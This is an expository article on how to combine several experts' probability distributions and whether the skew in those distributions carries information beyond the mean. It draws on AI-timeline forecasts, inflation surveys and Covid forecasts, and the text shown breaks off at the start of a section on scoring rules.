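# Combining Experts' Probability Distributions: Does Skew Carry Information Beyond the Mean?

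## What a forecast distribution says beyond its average

A point forecast predicts an uncertain quantity with a single number, such as inflation of 2.4% next year. A forecast distribution spreads probability over all the values the quantity might take, which also shows how uncertain the forecaster is and in which direction large surprises are more likely. A point forecast can be calculated from a distribution, but not the other way round. Governments, central banks and research groups often ask several experts the same question and combine their answers. Early work on combining forecasts dealt mostly with point forecasts, which are easier to obtain, but recent work has moved towards whole distributions, according to the review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019).

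Many experts' distributions are skewed, with a long tail on one side. Anyone who combines them has to decide how to treat the skew, which may reflect knowledge that the average leaves out or may only result from the wording of the question.

### One forecast, three centres

Forecasts of dates are often skewed to the right, because a future event cannot happen before today but can happen very late. One example is the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 for the year when an AI system would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord and published by Forethought, discusses this distribution. The most likely single year, the mode, was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the system would exist by then. The median, with half the probability on either side,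 was 2030. The 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo's view has since moved. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance that such a system would arrive before 2028.

Its mean, the probability-weighted average, lies later still and depends largely on the far tail. Kokotajlo's distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. If each term is dated at its midpoint, the mean comes to about 2035 when the dates in the last 24% average 2050, and about 2042 when they average 2080. The mode and the median are the same in both cases. A distribution with any probability on "never" has no finite mean.

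Newspapers confused these centres in early 2026, when several covered a delay in the *AI 2027* forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that some of the articles had compared an old mode with a new median. The whole team's modal year had been close to 2027, as co-author Eli Lifland also explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario was published in April 2025, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. His median had therefore moved by roughly two and a half years, and comparing the new median with 2027 made the move look about a year longer.

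The choice between a forecast's mean and median can matter a lot. A post on the forum LessWrong, *metaculus and medians*, used the published distribution of a crowd forecast of monkeypox infections to calculate its mean. The mean was about 1.73 million, some seven times the median of 250,000, because the crowd saw a 10% chance of nearly five million infections or more. The mean is arguably the relevant figure for someone planning vaccine supply.

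An expert asked for a "best guess" may report the mean, median or mode of their distribution. In theory, the choice depends on the penalty for being wrong. Tilmann Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) sets out the standard result: the mean is the best answer under squared error and the median under absolute error, so whoever asks should either disclose the penalty or say which measure they want. Surveys often do neither. In *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, Kröger and Pierrot (2019) showed laboratory participants a known distribution and asked for a best guess of the next random draw. Most answers fell close to the mean, median or mode, with the majority at the mode. Only 5% of the forecasts were based on a percentile.

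In real surveys too, laypeople's forecasts seem not to be means, though professionals' forecasts may be. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, analysed nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve survey about people's own future earnings. They tested whether the answers were rational forecasts of the mean, median or mode, in which case information available at the time should not have predicted the errors. The answers failed as means and medians but passed as modes, whereas Federal Reserve staff forecasts of US GDP passed only as means. Passing does not prove which centre people reported, and all three failed for younger respondents with below-median incomes. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that a survey's "best guess" is a mean.

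A forecaster who holds Kokotajlo's distribution and reports its mode sees a 73% chance that the event will come after the reported year. Over many such forecasts, an observer who saw only the reported years would find that events usually came later than forecast. The observer could take this for bias, although the forecaster had made no mistake.

### Measuring spread and lopsidedness

Statisticians describe the shape of a distribution with averages of powers of the distance from the mean. Write X for the uncertain quantity, μ for its mean and E for a probability-weighted average:

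- The **variance** is E[(X − μ)²], the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, σ.
- The **third central moment** is E[(X − μ)³]. Cubing keeps the sign of each distance, so a long right tail makes the result positive and a long left tail makes it negative.
- The **skewness coefficient** is the third central moment divided by σ³, which removes the units.
- The **kurtosis** is E[(X − μ)⁴] divided by σ⁴. It reflects the weight of the tails on both sides, and equals 3 for the normal, bell-shaped distribution.

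Suppose an analyst thinks a project will take 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10 years, each with a probability of 20%. The mean is 4 years, the variance 10, the third central moment 36 and the skewness coefficient about 1.14. The 10-year outcome contributes 216 to the sum of cubed distances from the mean, and the other four together contribute −36. If the analyst changes the last outcome from 10 years to 20, the median stays at 3 years, but the third central moment rises fourteenfold, from 36 to 504. The increase comes from a single judgement about the far tail, which is probably the analyst's least reliable.

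Quantile skewness avoids this sensitivity by using only three points of the distribution. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, and the formula is

(upper quantile + lower quantile − 2 × median) / (upper quantile − lower quantile).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and is zero when the two outer quantiles are equally far from the median. With quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) it is called Bowley skewness, which *Mean skewness measures* (2019) traces to textbooks by Yule in 1912 and Bowley in 1920. With the 10th and 90th percentiles it is called Kelley skewness. Definitions vary a little, and the software package *rquest* (2024) divides by the distance between the quartiles even when the outer quantiles are further out, so its values can exceed 1 and can't be compared directly with those from the formula above.

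Two crowd forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus differ in skew. For *How many deaths due to monkeypox will be estimated to have occurred* (2022), the quartiles were 186 and 432 around a median of 272, which gives a Bowley skewness of 0.30. For *What will be the total number of monkeypox cases in the United States*, the quartiles were 18,340 and 20,510 around a median of 19,330, which gives a skewness of 0.09, so the forecast was nearly symmetric.

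Quantile measures of skewness are more stable than the skewness coefficient when an expert has supplied only a few points. The coefficient requires the entire distribution, so an analyst with three quantiles must first fit a curve through them. The result then depends heavily on the part of the curve beyond the outermost quantiles, about which the expert gave no information. Quantile skewness is calculated directly from the expert's numbers. It also exists for distributions whose moments are infinite, as *An Extension of the Generalized Linear Failure Rate Distribution* (2016) notes for the Bowley version. *Variable screening based on Gaussian Centered L-moments* (2019) ranks several skewness measures by resistance to outliers, with Bowley's first and the ordinary coefficient last.

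Because of this steadiness, the Bowley skewness will not reflect anything experts know about extreme outcomes. In the project example, the quartiles are 2 and 4 years around a median of 3, so the Bowley skewness is exactly zero whether the last outcome is 10 years or 20. The Kelley skewness does reflect the tail, rising from 0.56 when the last outcome is 10 years to 0.79 when it is 20.

Skew also depends on the scale. Measured in years from the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile were about 1, 4 and 25, for a Kelley skewness of 0.75. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the same three numbers give about 0.14. Much of the skew disappears for a forecaster who thinks in ratios and treats a quarter of the expected time and six times the expected time as comparable errors. But some of it may reflect a view about the world. One possible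 reason, given in a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, is that computing power and the research workforce are likely to grow more slowly further out, which spreads the late probability over more years.

### How much shape an answer reveals

Experts usually give their distributions in one of four forms.

Economic surveys tend to use histogram bins. The US and euro-area surveys of professional forecasters ask economists to divide 100% among ranges of inflation or growth, and also to give a point forecast. In *Surveys of Professionals*, Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) single out this combination as distinctive. It lets a researcher check whether a person's point forecast is closest to the mean, median or mode of their histogram. With enough bins, a histogram can also show skew, heavy tails and even two separate peaks. Its weakness is that the outermost bins usually have no outer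 limit, so the researcher has to assume where the probability in them lies, and the third central moment depends on that assumption. The choice of bins can also influence the forecasters' answers.

A three-point estimate consists of a low value, a best guess and a high value. It shows little more than whether the high value is further from the best guess than the low value is. The meaning of the terms may not be clear either, since "low" might be a 10th percentile or the worst case imaginable. If the best guess is a mode, treating it as a median distorts the skew. For example, using 2028 instead of 2030 as the middle value would raise Kokotajlo's Kelley skewness from 0.75 to about 0.92.

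Asking for quantiles removes that ambiguity. The questioner fixes the probabilities, commonly 5%, 50% and 95%, and the expert supplies the values. Three quantiles are enough to calculate a single value of quantile skewness, but they can't distinguish heavy tails from a wide distribution, because the quantile version of kurtosis needs six quantiles.

The last form is the yes-or-no probability. A single answer to "Will it happen by 2036?" doesn't show the shape of the distribution, but answers for several dates give points on it. According to the AI Futures Project post, Lifland held roughly this view in 2021: more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The probability rises from over 10% to about 50% in 24 years, then by only about another sixth in the next 40, so the distribution is clearly skewed to the right. The forecast gives no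 dates for the remaining third of the probability.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a candidate winning an election, a single probability p specifies the whole distribution. If we code the event as 1 and its absence as 0, the mean is p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the skewness coefficient is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)). The mean of one person's forecast therefore determines its skew, so any additional information has to come from differences between people.

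### Skew within a forecaster and skew across forecasters

Within-forecaster skew is the lopsidedness of one person's own distribution, such as that of the analyst who gives 20% each to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 years. Cross-forecaster skew is lopsidedness in how different people's forecasts are spread around their average. Suppose five analysts are each certain of the project's length, and their answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 years. The panel's answers are skewed to the right, even though no analyst's own distribution is skewed.

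Averaging the probabilities of the five analysts who are each certain gives the same distribution as the single uncertain analyst's. A reader who sees only the averaged distribution cannot tell the two cases apart, though they call for different explanations. The single analyst's long tail reflects a risk that one person has weighed against the alternatives, while the panel's exists because one member disagrees with the other four, perhaps because of better information, a different reading of the question, or a mistake.

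In real panels, the skew of a combined distribution usually comes from both the shapes of the individual distributions and the spacing of their medians. Ord's Forethought essay reproduces forecasts made in 2023 by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. All three distributions were skewed to the right with much the same shape, but their medians were far apart. A combination of the three inherits skew from the individual shapes, and the spacing of the medians can increase or reduce it.

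### Three claims about skew

People who think that skew deserves attention may have any of three claims in mind.

**Including skew makes the combined distribution more accurate.** This claim is about skew within each expert's distribution. A fair test compares a combination of the experts' original distributions with a combination of symmetric distributions that have the same means and variances. Outperforming a combination of point forecasts would not be enough to support the claim, since the gain might come entirely from knowing how uncertain the experts were. Both combinations need to use the same method, because some methods create or remove skew.

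**Stated skew predicts the direction in which the central forecast will miss.** This is partly arithmetic. If the central forecast is the mode or median of a right-skewed distribution, the average outcome will usually exceed it even when the distribution is correct. If the central forecast is the mean and the distribution is correct, the misses average zero however strong the skew. In the project example, three of the five outcomes fall short of the 4-year mean by a total of six years, and one exceeds it by six. The claim is therefore interesting mainly when the central forecast is a mean. If outcomes regularly landed on the side of the longer tail, that would suggest that forecasters had noticed a risk but given it too little weight in their central forecast.

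**Skew across experts may mean that some are better informed.** Suppose nine of ten experts give an event a 10% chance and the tenth gives it 70%. The median is 10% and the mean is 16%. Even the mean is too low if the tenth expert has evidence the others lack, but it is too high if that expert misunderstood the question. The ten forecasts are the same in both cases, so we need a record of resolved questions to tell whether experts in the tail tend to be right.

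## How each way of combining distributions creates or removes skew

Three economists, A, B and C, each forecast next year's inflation with a normal distribution, which is symmetric. A's has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, B's has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and C's has a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 3 points. Their combined forecast can still be skewed, depending on the method used to combine them. The linear pool gives it a strong right skew, quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool give it none, and the median pool gives it a slight left skew.

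There is no agreed way to choose among these rules. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), a survey written mainly for engineers who merge data from several sensors, describes no single rule as universally accepted or best in every case.

### The linear pool

The linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that forecaster i gives to outcomes no higher than x, and wᵢ is that forecaster's weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the pool is

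F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x).

With equal weights, the linear pool averages the experts' probabilities at each value of x. A gives a 97.7% chance to inflation of 4% or less, B gives 84.1% and C gives 15.9%, so the pool gives 65.9%. This is called "vertical averaging" because the averaging runs vertically on a graph with inflation along the bottom and probability up the side. The linear pool is the most popular way of combining whole distributions, according to *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2021). The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the European Central Bank use versions of it to summarise their surveys of professional forecasters.

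The pool's mean, M, is the average of the individual means, here 4%. Its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, which the literature calls disagreement. A, B and C have variances of 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. Their means lie 2 points below, 1 point below and 3 points above M, so disagreement, the average of the squared distances, is 4.67. The pool's variance is therefore 8.33, and its standard deviation is 2.89.

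The third central moment can be split up in the same way. Drawing an outcome from the pool takes two steps: pick forecaster i with probability wᵢ, then draw X from that forecaster's distribution. The distance from M to X is the distance from M to the forecaster's own mean, mᵢ, plus the distance from mᵢ to X. Cubing this sum gives

(X − M)³ = (X − mᵢ)³ + 3(X − mᵢ)²(mᵢ − M) + 3(X − mᵢ)(mᵢ − M)² + (mᵢ − M)³.

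Next, average over forecaster i's distribution. The average of (X − mᵢ)³ is the forecaster's own third central moment, tᵢ, and the average of (X − mᵢ)² is the forecaster's variance, vᵢ. The average of X − mᵢ is zero, so the term that contains it drops out. Averaging the rest over all the forecasters gives

third central moment of the pool = average of tᵢ + 3 × covariance of mᵢ and vᵢ + average of (mᵢ − M)³.

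The average of tᵢ is the contribution of within-forecaster skew. For A, B and C it is zero.

The average of (mᵢ − M)³ measures the skew of the forecasters' means. For A, B and C it is (−8 − 1 + 27)/3 = 6, which is positive because C's mean is further above the average than either of the others is below it.

The covariance, which fits neither category, is positive when the forecasters who expect high outcomes are also the most uncertain. Their wide distributions lengthen the pool's upper tail, while the narrow distributions of those who expect low outcomes leave the lower tail short. In the example, the economist with the highest forecast is also the least sure of it. The covariance is 8, which adds 24 to the third moment, or four fifths of the total of 0 + 24 + 6 = 30. Dividing that total by the cube of the standard deviation gives a skewness coefficient of about 1.25.

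This can happen even when the means are spread symmetrically. Two normal forecasts with means of 2 and 6 and standard deviations of 1 and 3 give a linear pool with a skewness of 0.89, all of it from the covariance. The covariance can also outweigh the spacing of the means. If A and C swap standard deviations, making A the uncertain one, the third moment falls from 30 to −10 and the pool skews left.

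Forecasts of dates are especially likely to have a positive covariance. Someone who expects an event in 40 years is usually uncertain by more years than someone who expects it in four. If the forecasters' distributions have the same shape on a logarithmic scale and differ only in their medians, each standard deviation in years is proportional to the median, and the linear pool's right tail grows as the forecasters disagree more.

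A linear pool's skewness is therefore a poor guide to whether the experts saw lopsided risks. Suppose A, B and C kept their means and standard deviations, but each had a skewness coefficient of 1. The pool's coefficient would rise only from 1.25 to about 1.65. Nearly all of that increase would come from C, which would contribute 27 times as much as A or B because a forecaster's third moment grows with the cube of the standard deviation.

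### Quantile averaging

Quantile averaging starts from the probabilities and averages the values. If Fᵢ⁻¹(p) is the value that forecaster i thinks the outcome has probability p of not exceeding, the combined forecast is

F⁻¹(p) = w₁F₁⁻¹(p) + w₂F₂⁻¹(p) + … + wₙFₙ⁻¹(p).

For p = 90%, the three economists' values are 3.28%, 4.28% and 10.84%, which average 6.14%, much lower than the linear pool's 90th percentile of about 8.6%. Repeating this averaging for every p gives the whole combined distribution. On the same graph as before, the averaging is horizontal.

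The quantile average of A, B and C is a normal distribution with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 1.67, the average of their standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3. When forecasts differ only in location and width, their quantile average keeps their shape. If A, B and C all had the same right-skewed shape with a skewness coefficient of 1, their quantile average would also have a skewness coefficient of 1.

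Averaging the quantiles of symmetric forecasts always gives a symmetric result, regardless of how the means are spaced or how they covary with the variances. In a symmetric forecast, the 10th and 90th percentiles are equally far from the median, as is every other such pair, and averaging preserves this. When the forecasts are skewed, the Bowley skewness of the combined forecast is an average of the individual values, weighted by the distance between each forecaster's quartiles. This is because the numerator and denominator of Bowley skewness are both sums and differences of quantiles, so quantile averaging averages each of them separately. The combined skewness therefore always lies within the range of the individual values.

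Quantile averaging treats disagreement about location as noise around a common centre. In the earlier panel, an extreme case, five analysts were each certain of a different project length. Their quantile average is 4 years with complete certainty, although only one of them forecast 4 years.

The result of averaging quantiles also depends on the scale. If one expert's median is 4 years away and another's is 40, their average is 22 years, but averaging the logarithms gives about 12.6 years. For distant dates, an analyst who averages quantiles therefore has to decide whether forecasters' errors are better measured in years or as ratios. The linear, logarithmic and median pools give the same result on either scale, provided that the median is taken over an odd number of forecasts.

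### The logarithmic and median pools

The logarithmic pool multiplies densities instead of averaging probabilities. A density, fᵢ(x), is the height of forecaster i's probability curve at x. The pool is

f(x) = f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ / K,

where K is whatever number makes the total probability equal 1. A product of normal curves is another normal curve, so the pool of the three economists has no skew. Each mean counts in proportion to 1 divided by the variance, which gives C one nineteenth of the total weight. The combined mean is 2.74% and the standard deviation 1.19.

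The logarithmic pool gives confident forecasts great weight. If any forecaster thinks a value is impossible, the pool gives it zero probability, whatever the others say, and the pool has a long tail only where every forecaster's density falls slowly. The pool can create skew from symmetric distributions other than the normal. For example, if the forecasters use Laplace distributions, which have a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal, the pool of a narrow forecast and a wide one peaks at the narrow forecast's centre and has a longer tail towards the wide one's.

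For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool becomes the geometric mean of odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 3.2%, while the linear pool gives 5.5%. The post recommends the linear pool for someone who wants to trust the experts but doesn't know which one to trust. This recommendation is right if one of the two probabilities is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one. It is less convincing if the experts have seen different evidence, because then neither probability is correct and the best answer may not lie between them.

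The median pool takes the middle of the forecasters' probabilities at each value of x. With an odd number of forecasters, taking the middle quantile at each probability level gives the same distribution. For A, B and C, the middle probability is B's at every inflation rate above 1%. It is C's between −0.5% and 1%, because C's wide distribution puts more probability on very low inflation than B's does, and A's below −0.5%. The pool is nearly identical to B's forecast but has a longer lower tail, with a skewness of about −0.27. Although C expects the highest inflation of the three, C's forecast only makes very low inflation more likely in the pool. The Bowley skewness is zero because the pool's quartiles and median are all B's.

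The table compares the four rules, with equal weights for A, B and C.

| Rule | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Skewness coefficient | Chance of inflation above 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4.00 | 2.89 | 1.25 | 16.7% |
| Quantile averaging | 4.00 | 1.67 | 0 | 3.6% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0 | 0.02% |
| Median pool | 2.99 | 1.04 | −0.27 | 0.003% |

The four methods differ greatly in the upper tail. C gives inflation above 7% a 50% chance. The linear pool keeps a third of that probability, and the median pool keeps almost none. The linear pool is much the safest of the four if C knows something that A and B don't, but the worst if C has misread the question.

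### Why the linear pool is too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide whenever the forecasts differ.

The proof uses the percentile at which the outcome falls in a forecast. If a forecaster gave inflation a 30% chance of being at or below its actual value, the percentile is 0.3. Over many calibrated forecasts, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. In the linear pool, the outcome's percentile is the average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts. This average has a variance below 1/12 unless the individual percentiles are always equal, so outcomes land near the middle of the pool too often and in its tails too rarely.

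Gneiting and Ranjan also ran a simulation with three calibrated forecasters, who all knew one common factor and each knew one private factor. The variance of the linear pool's percentiles was 0.066, well below the 0.083 of a calibrated forecast. The pool still beat the best individual forecaster on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the density a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. The pool averaged −1.922 and the best forecaster −1.992. A pool can be badly calibrated and still be more accurate than its members, because it draws on more information.

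Knüppel and Krüger calculated that if the individual variances are right on average, the linear pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement. Disagreement here is the variance of the individual means. For any outcome, the average squared error of the individual means equals the squared error of the pool's mean plus the disagreement. The average individual variance therefore already exceeds the pool's expected squared error by the expected disagreement. The linear pool adds the disagreement a second time, because its variance is the average individual variance plus the disagreement.

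Knüppel and Krüger proposed a centred linear pool, which removes the disagreement between forecasters' means by shifting every forecast to the common mean before averaging the probabilities. This halves the excess variance. It also removes both cross-forecaster terms from the third moment and leaves only the average of tᵢ, so any remaining skew comes from the shapes of the individual forecasts. For A, B and C, the centred pool has a standard deviation of 1.91 and no skew.

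They compared the two pools on 170 quarters of US inflation between 1976 and 2018, combining two forecasts with equal weights. One forecast came from a statistical model and the other from a model built around survey forecasts. The logarithmic scores, this time with the sign reversed so that lower is better, hardly differed at the shortest horizon, where the linear pool scored 1.391 and the centred pool 1.396. At the longest horizon, five quarters, the centred pool scored 1.656 and the linear pool 1.669, a small but statistically significant difference. Both individual forecasts were too wide, which favours any rule that narrows the combined distribution.

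Disagreement also has a benefit. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extended these results to a family of accuracy measures that includes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS compares the entire cumulative distribution with the outcome, and lower scores are better. For every measure in the family,

score of the linear pool = average score of its members − disagreement,

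where disagreement is now the average distance between the members' whole distributions, as measured by the same score. The gain over the average member is therefore known before the outcome is. But disagreement also raises the error that the pool's own distribution implies. With members that judge their own accuracy correctly on average, these two effects make the pool underconfident by twice the expected disagreement, just as with the variance.

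In one of Krüger's simulations, three equally good forecasters each observed a different part of what determined the outcome. The linear pool had an average variance of 4.17, but the average squared error of its mean was 2.83. Quantile averaging reduced the variance to 3.5, still too large. Krüger also proved that, under mild conditions, quantile averaging of perfectly calibrated forecasts cannot give a perfectly calibrated forecast either. In the simulation, quantile averaging improved the CRPS only from 0.96 to 0.95. A forecaster with all three pieces of information would have scored 0.68, so switching from the linear pool to quantile averaging recovered very little of the accuracy lost by combining forecasts instead of evidence.

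In real data, disagreement can be small for years and then suddenly matter. Krüger combined survey-based forecasts of two US inflation measures with those of a statistical model. For the current quarter, disagreement accounted for 7% of the pool's expected score on average, but for 47% in the last quarter of 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020. In both crises, the pool was wide because the model's forecast was out of date. The survey forecasters had seen news from within the quarter and correctly predicted lower inflation than the model did.

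### Whether quantile averaging is more accurate

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that quantile averaging gives the same mean as the linear pool but always a lower variance. If the forecasts are symmetric, single-peaked and equally wide, and their means are spread symmetrically, the quantile average also has narrower central intervals. They argued that quantile averaging may be better even when the linear pool is already too narrow, because its shape is different. For example, with two well-separated normal forecasts of equal width, the linear pool has two peaks, while the quantile average has a single peak between them. Their tests on growth and inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters supported quantile averaging.

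Later evidence is less favourable to quantile averaging. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) took 49 studies conducted since 2006 in which experts gave distributions for quantities, and tested whether outcomes fell between the combined quantiles as often as they should. Quantile averaging failed the test at the 5% significance level in 28 studies, while the equally weighted linear pool failed in only two. Quantile averaging gave narrower, more informative distributions, but many were overconfident.

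The calibration of the individual forecasts can explain both findings. The theorems about excess width assume that each forecaster is calibrated. When experts' own ranges are too narrow, the linear pool's extra width corrects part of the error, whereas quantile averaging leaves the ranges about as narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan offer the same explanation for the linear pool's success in practice. It therefore helps to check how often past outcomes fell outside the experts' ranges before choosing a rule.

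Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, showed that the median pool is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Under those conditions it is still too wide, but less so than the linear pool, because it largely ignores extreme forecasts, as A, B and C illustrate.

### Transformed and trimmed pools

An analyst can use past forecasts and outcomes to correct the linear pool's width and shape. Gneiting and Ranjan tested two such corrections. One, the spread-adjusted pool, multiplies each forecast's width by a constant, c, without moving the forecast's median, and then averages the probabilities. In their simulation the best value of c was 0.78, so the forecasts had to be narrower than calibrated ones for the pool to have the right width.

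The beta-transformed pool is more flexible. It first calculates the linear pool's probability F(x) and then applies a curve to it:

G(x) = B(F(x); α, β).

B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Setting α = β = 1 leaves the pool unchanged. Raising α above 1 thins the lower tail, and raising β above 1 thins the upper tail. A symmetric pool stays symmetric if α and β are equal and becomes skewed if they differ. For example, α = 1 and β = 2 turn a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 into one with a mean of −0.56 and a slight left skew (coefficient −0.14).

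The skew added by the beta transformation comes from how past outcomes compared with the pool's forecasts, not from skew in the experts' current forecasts. If outcomes have fallen in the pool's upper tail less often than forecast, the fitted β will tend to be higher and the upper tail thinner, whether or not the experts see an asymmetric risk this time. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, which had no asymmetry, the estimates of α and β were nearly equal, at 1.49 and 1.44. The logarithmic score improved from −1.922 for the linear pool to −1.892 for the spread-adjusted pool and −1.886 for the beta-transformed pool.

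Exterior trimming drops the forecasts with the lowest and highest means and takes the linear pool of the rest, which narrows the result. Interior trimming drops the central forecasts, which widens it. With A, B and C, exterior trimming leaves only B's symmetric forecast, while interior trimming leaves A and C, whose pool has a mean of 4.5%, a standard deviation of 3.35 and a skewness of 0.80. Exterior trimming therefore tends to discard cross-forecaster skew along with the outliers that cause it, and is a good idea only if those outliers are usually wrong.

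### Averaging at an angle

If vertical averaging is often too wide and horizontal averaging often too narrow, something in between may do better. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, average along sloping lines. They draw parallel lines that fall from left to right across a graph of the forecasters' cumulative distributions. Each line crosses every forecaster's curve once, and the average of these crossing points is one point on the combined curve. An angle of 0° (horizontal lines) is quantile averaging, and 90° (vertical lines) is the linear pool. They use past data to choose the angle, whose meaning depends on the scale of the graph's axes.

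At every angle, the combined mean is the average of the individual means. The variance is lower than the linear pool's at every angle below 90°. If the forecasts are symmetric, single-peaked and equally wide, the variance rises steadily with the angle, from the quantile average's variance at 0° to the linear pool's at 90°. The skew that the linear pool creates when experts disagree is absent at 0° and fully present at 90°.

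Taylor and Meng tested the method on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of forecasts by many research teams. The forecasts covered the 50 states, Washington DC and the whole country, one to four weeks ahead, with 74 weeks for testing. The table shows how much more accurate each method was than an equally weighted linear pool, measured by a close approximation to the CRPS.

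| Method | All 52 series | US total only |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | −5.0% | +5.5% |
| Angular averaging | +0.8% | +4.8% |
| Median pool | +1.9% | +3.7% |
| Linear pool, exterior trimming | +2.8% | +5.6% |
| Linear pool, interior trimming | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| Linear pool, weighted by past accuracy | +2.0% | +6.8% |
| Angular averaging, weighted by past accuracy | +2.7% | +11.6% |
| Beta-transformed pool, weighted by past accuracy | −1.4% | +14.6% |

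Angular averaging did slightly better across the 52 series than either of the methods it lies between. The median pool, which needs no fitting, did better than angular averaging, and exterior trimming did best. Trimming may have been unusually helpful here, since some teams occasionally submitted wildly implausible forecasts, possibly because of software errors. The result could be different for a panel whose outlying members have thought carefully about the question. The beta-transformed pool was the best method for the national total but one of the worst overall, which suggests that its two parameters were hard to estimate from so few weeks.

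The differences were smaller for economic surveys. In US data through 2023, quantile averaging was 0.2% less accurate than the linear pool for growth and 1.4% more accurate for inflation. In the European Central Bank's survey, it was less accurate for all three variables, by 1.3% for growth, 1.6% for inflation and 2.9% for unemployment. The advantage that Lichtendahl and colleagues had found in the US survey was therefore very slight in the longer data and did not appear in the euro-area data. Angular averaging improved accuracy by 0.6% for US growth and 1.6% for US inflation, but it did not improve accuracy for euro-area growth or inflation and reduced it by 0.9% for euro-area unemployment.

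Taylor and Meng had a much longer record for electricity prices, with four years of daily forecasts for each hour of the day. When they combined three statistical models with equal weights, angular averaging was 0.6% more accurate than the linear pool on average, and significantly better for 16 of the 24 hours. Weighting the models by past accuracy improved the linear pool by 3.9%, and using those weights with angular averaging raised the gain to 4.5%. With this longer record, the beta-transformed pool did as well as weighted angular averaging.

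A single angle applies to the entire distribution, but the best angle may differ between the tails and the centre. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* (Yu, Taylor and Meng) introduces radial averaging, which changes the angle gradually by replacing the parallel lines with lines that fan out from one or more fixed points. With a single point at the bottom right of the graph, the lines are horizontal for the lowest outcomes and steepen until they are vertical for the highest. The lower tail then comes from quantile averaging and is short, while the upper tail comes from the linear pool and is long. Moving the point to the top left makes the lower tail long and the upper tail short. With two points, the combined forecast can be narrower than the quantile average or wider than the linear pool.

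Radial averaging can therefore produce a skewed forecast from symmetric ones. Yu and colleagues say this distinguishes it from vertical, horizontal and angular averaging, which they describe as giving a symmetric result whenever the individual forecasts are symmetric. That is true of horizontal averaging, but A, B and C are a counterexample for vertical averaging. Unlike the skew from vertical averaging, the skew from radial averaging comes from a fitted pattern of past errors, as it does in the beta-transformed pool, and does not require lopsided disagreement among the experts.

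In a test on the second half of the Covid data, radial averaging was 3.97% more accurate than the linear pool across the 52 series. Angular averaging was 2.17% more accurate than the linear pool, and quantile averaging was 4.51% less accurate. For the national total, quantile averaging was still the best of these methods, improving on the linear pool by 12.5%, compared with 11.1% for radial averaging. Yu and colleagues did not include the median pool or exterior trimming, both of which had beaten equally weighted angular averaging in the earlier study.

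Between the 40th and 80th percentiles, radial averaging was about as accurate as the linear pool, the best method in that range. In the upper tail, it was about as accurate as quantile averaging, which did best there. Its 95% intervals were also much narrower, averaging 369 deaths, compared with 492 for angular averaging and 706 for the linear pool. Because radial averaging changed both the width and the skew, the improvement in accuracy can't be credited to skew alone.

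## How to test whether skew carries information

To isolate the effect of skew, a test has to hold the mean and variance fixed, or at least separate their effects from that of skew.

### Scoring a skewed forecast against a symmetric one

A scoring rule turns a forecast distribution and an outcome into a single number. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give the formulas for two popular proper rules, the logarithmic score and the CRPS. If f is the forecast's density, F its cumulative probability and y the outcome, then

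LogS = −log f(y)

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is no higher than x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both.

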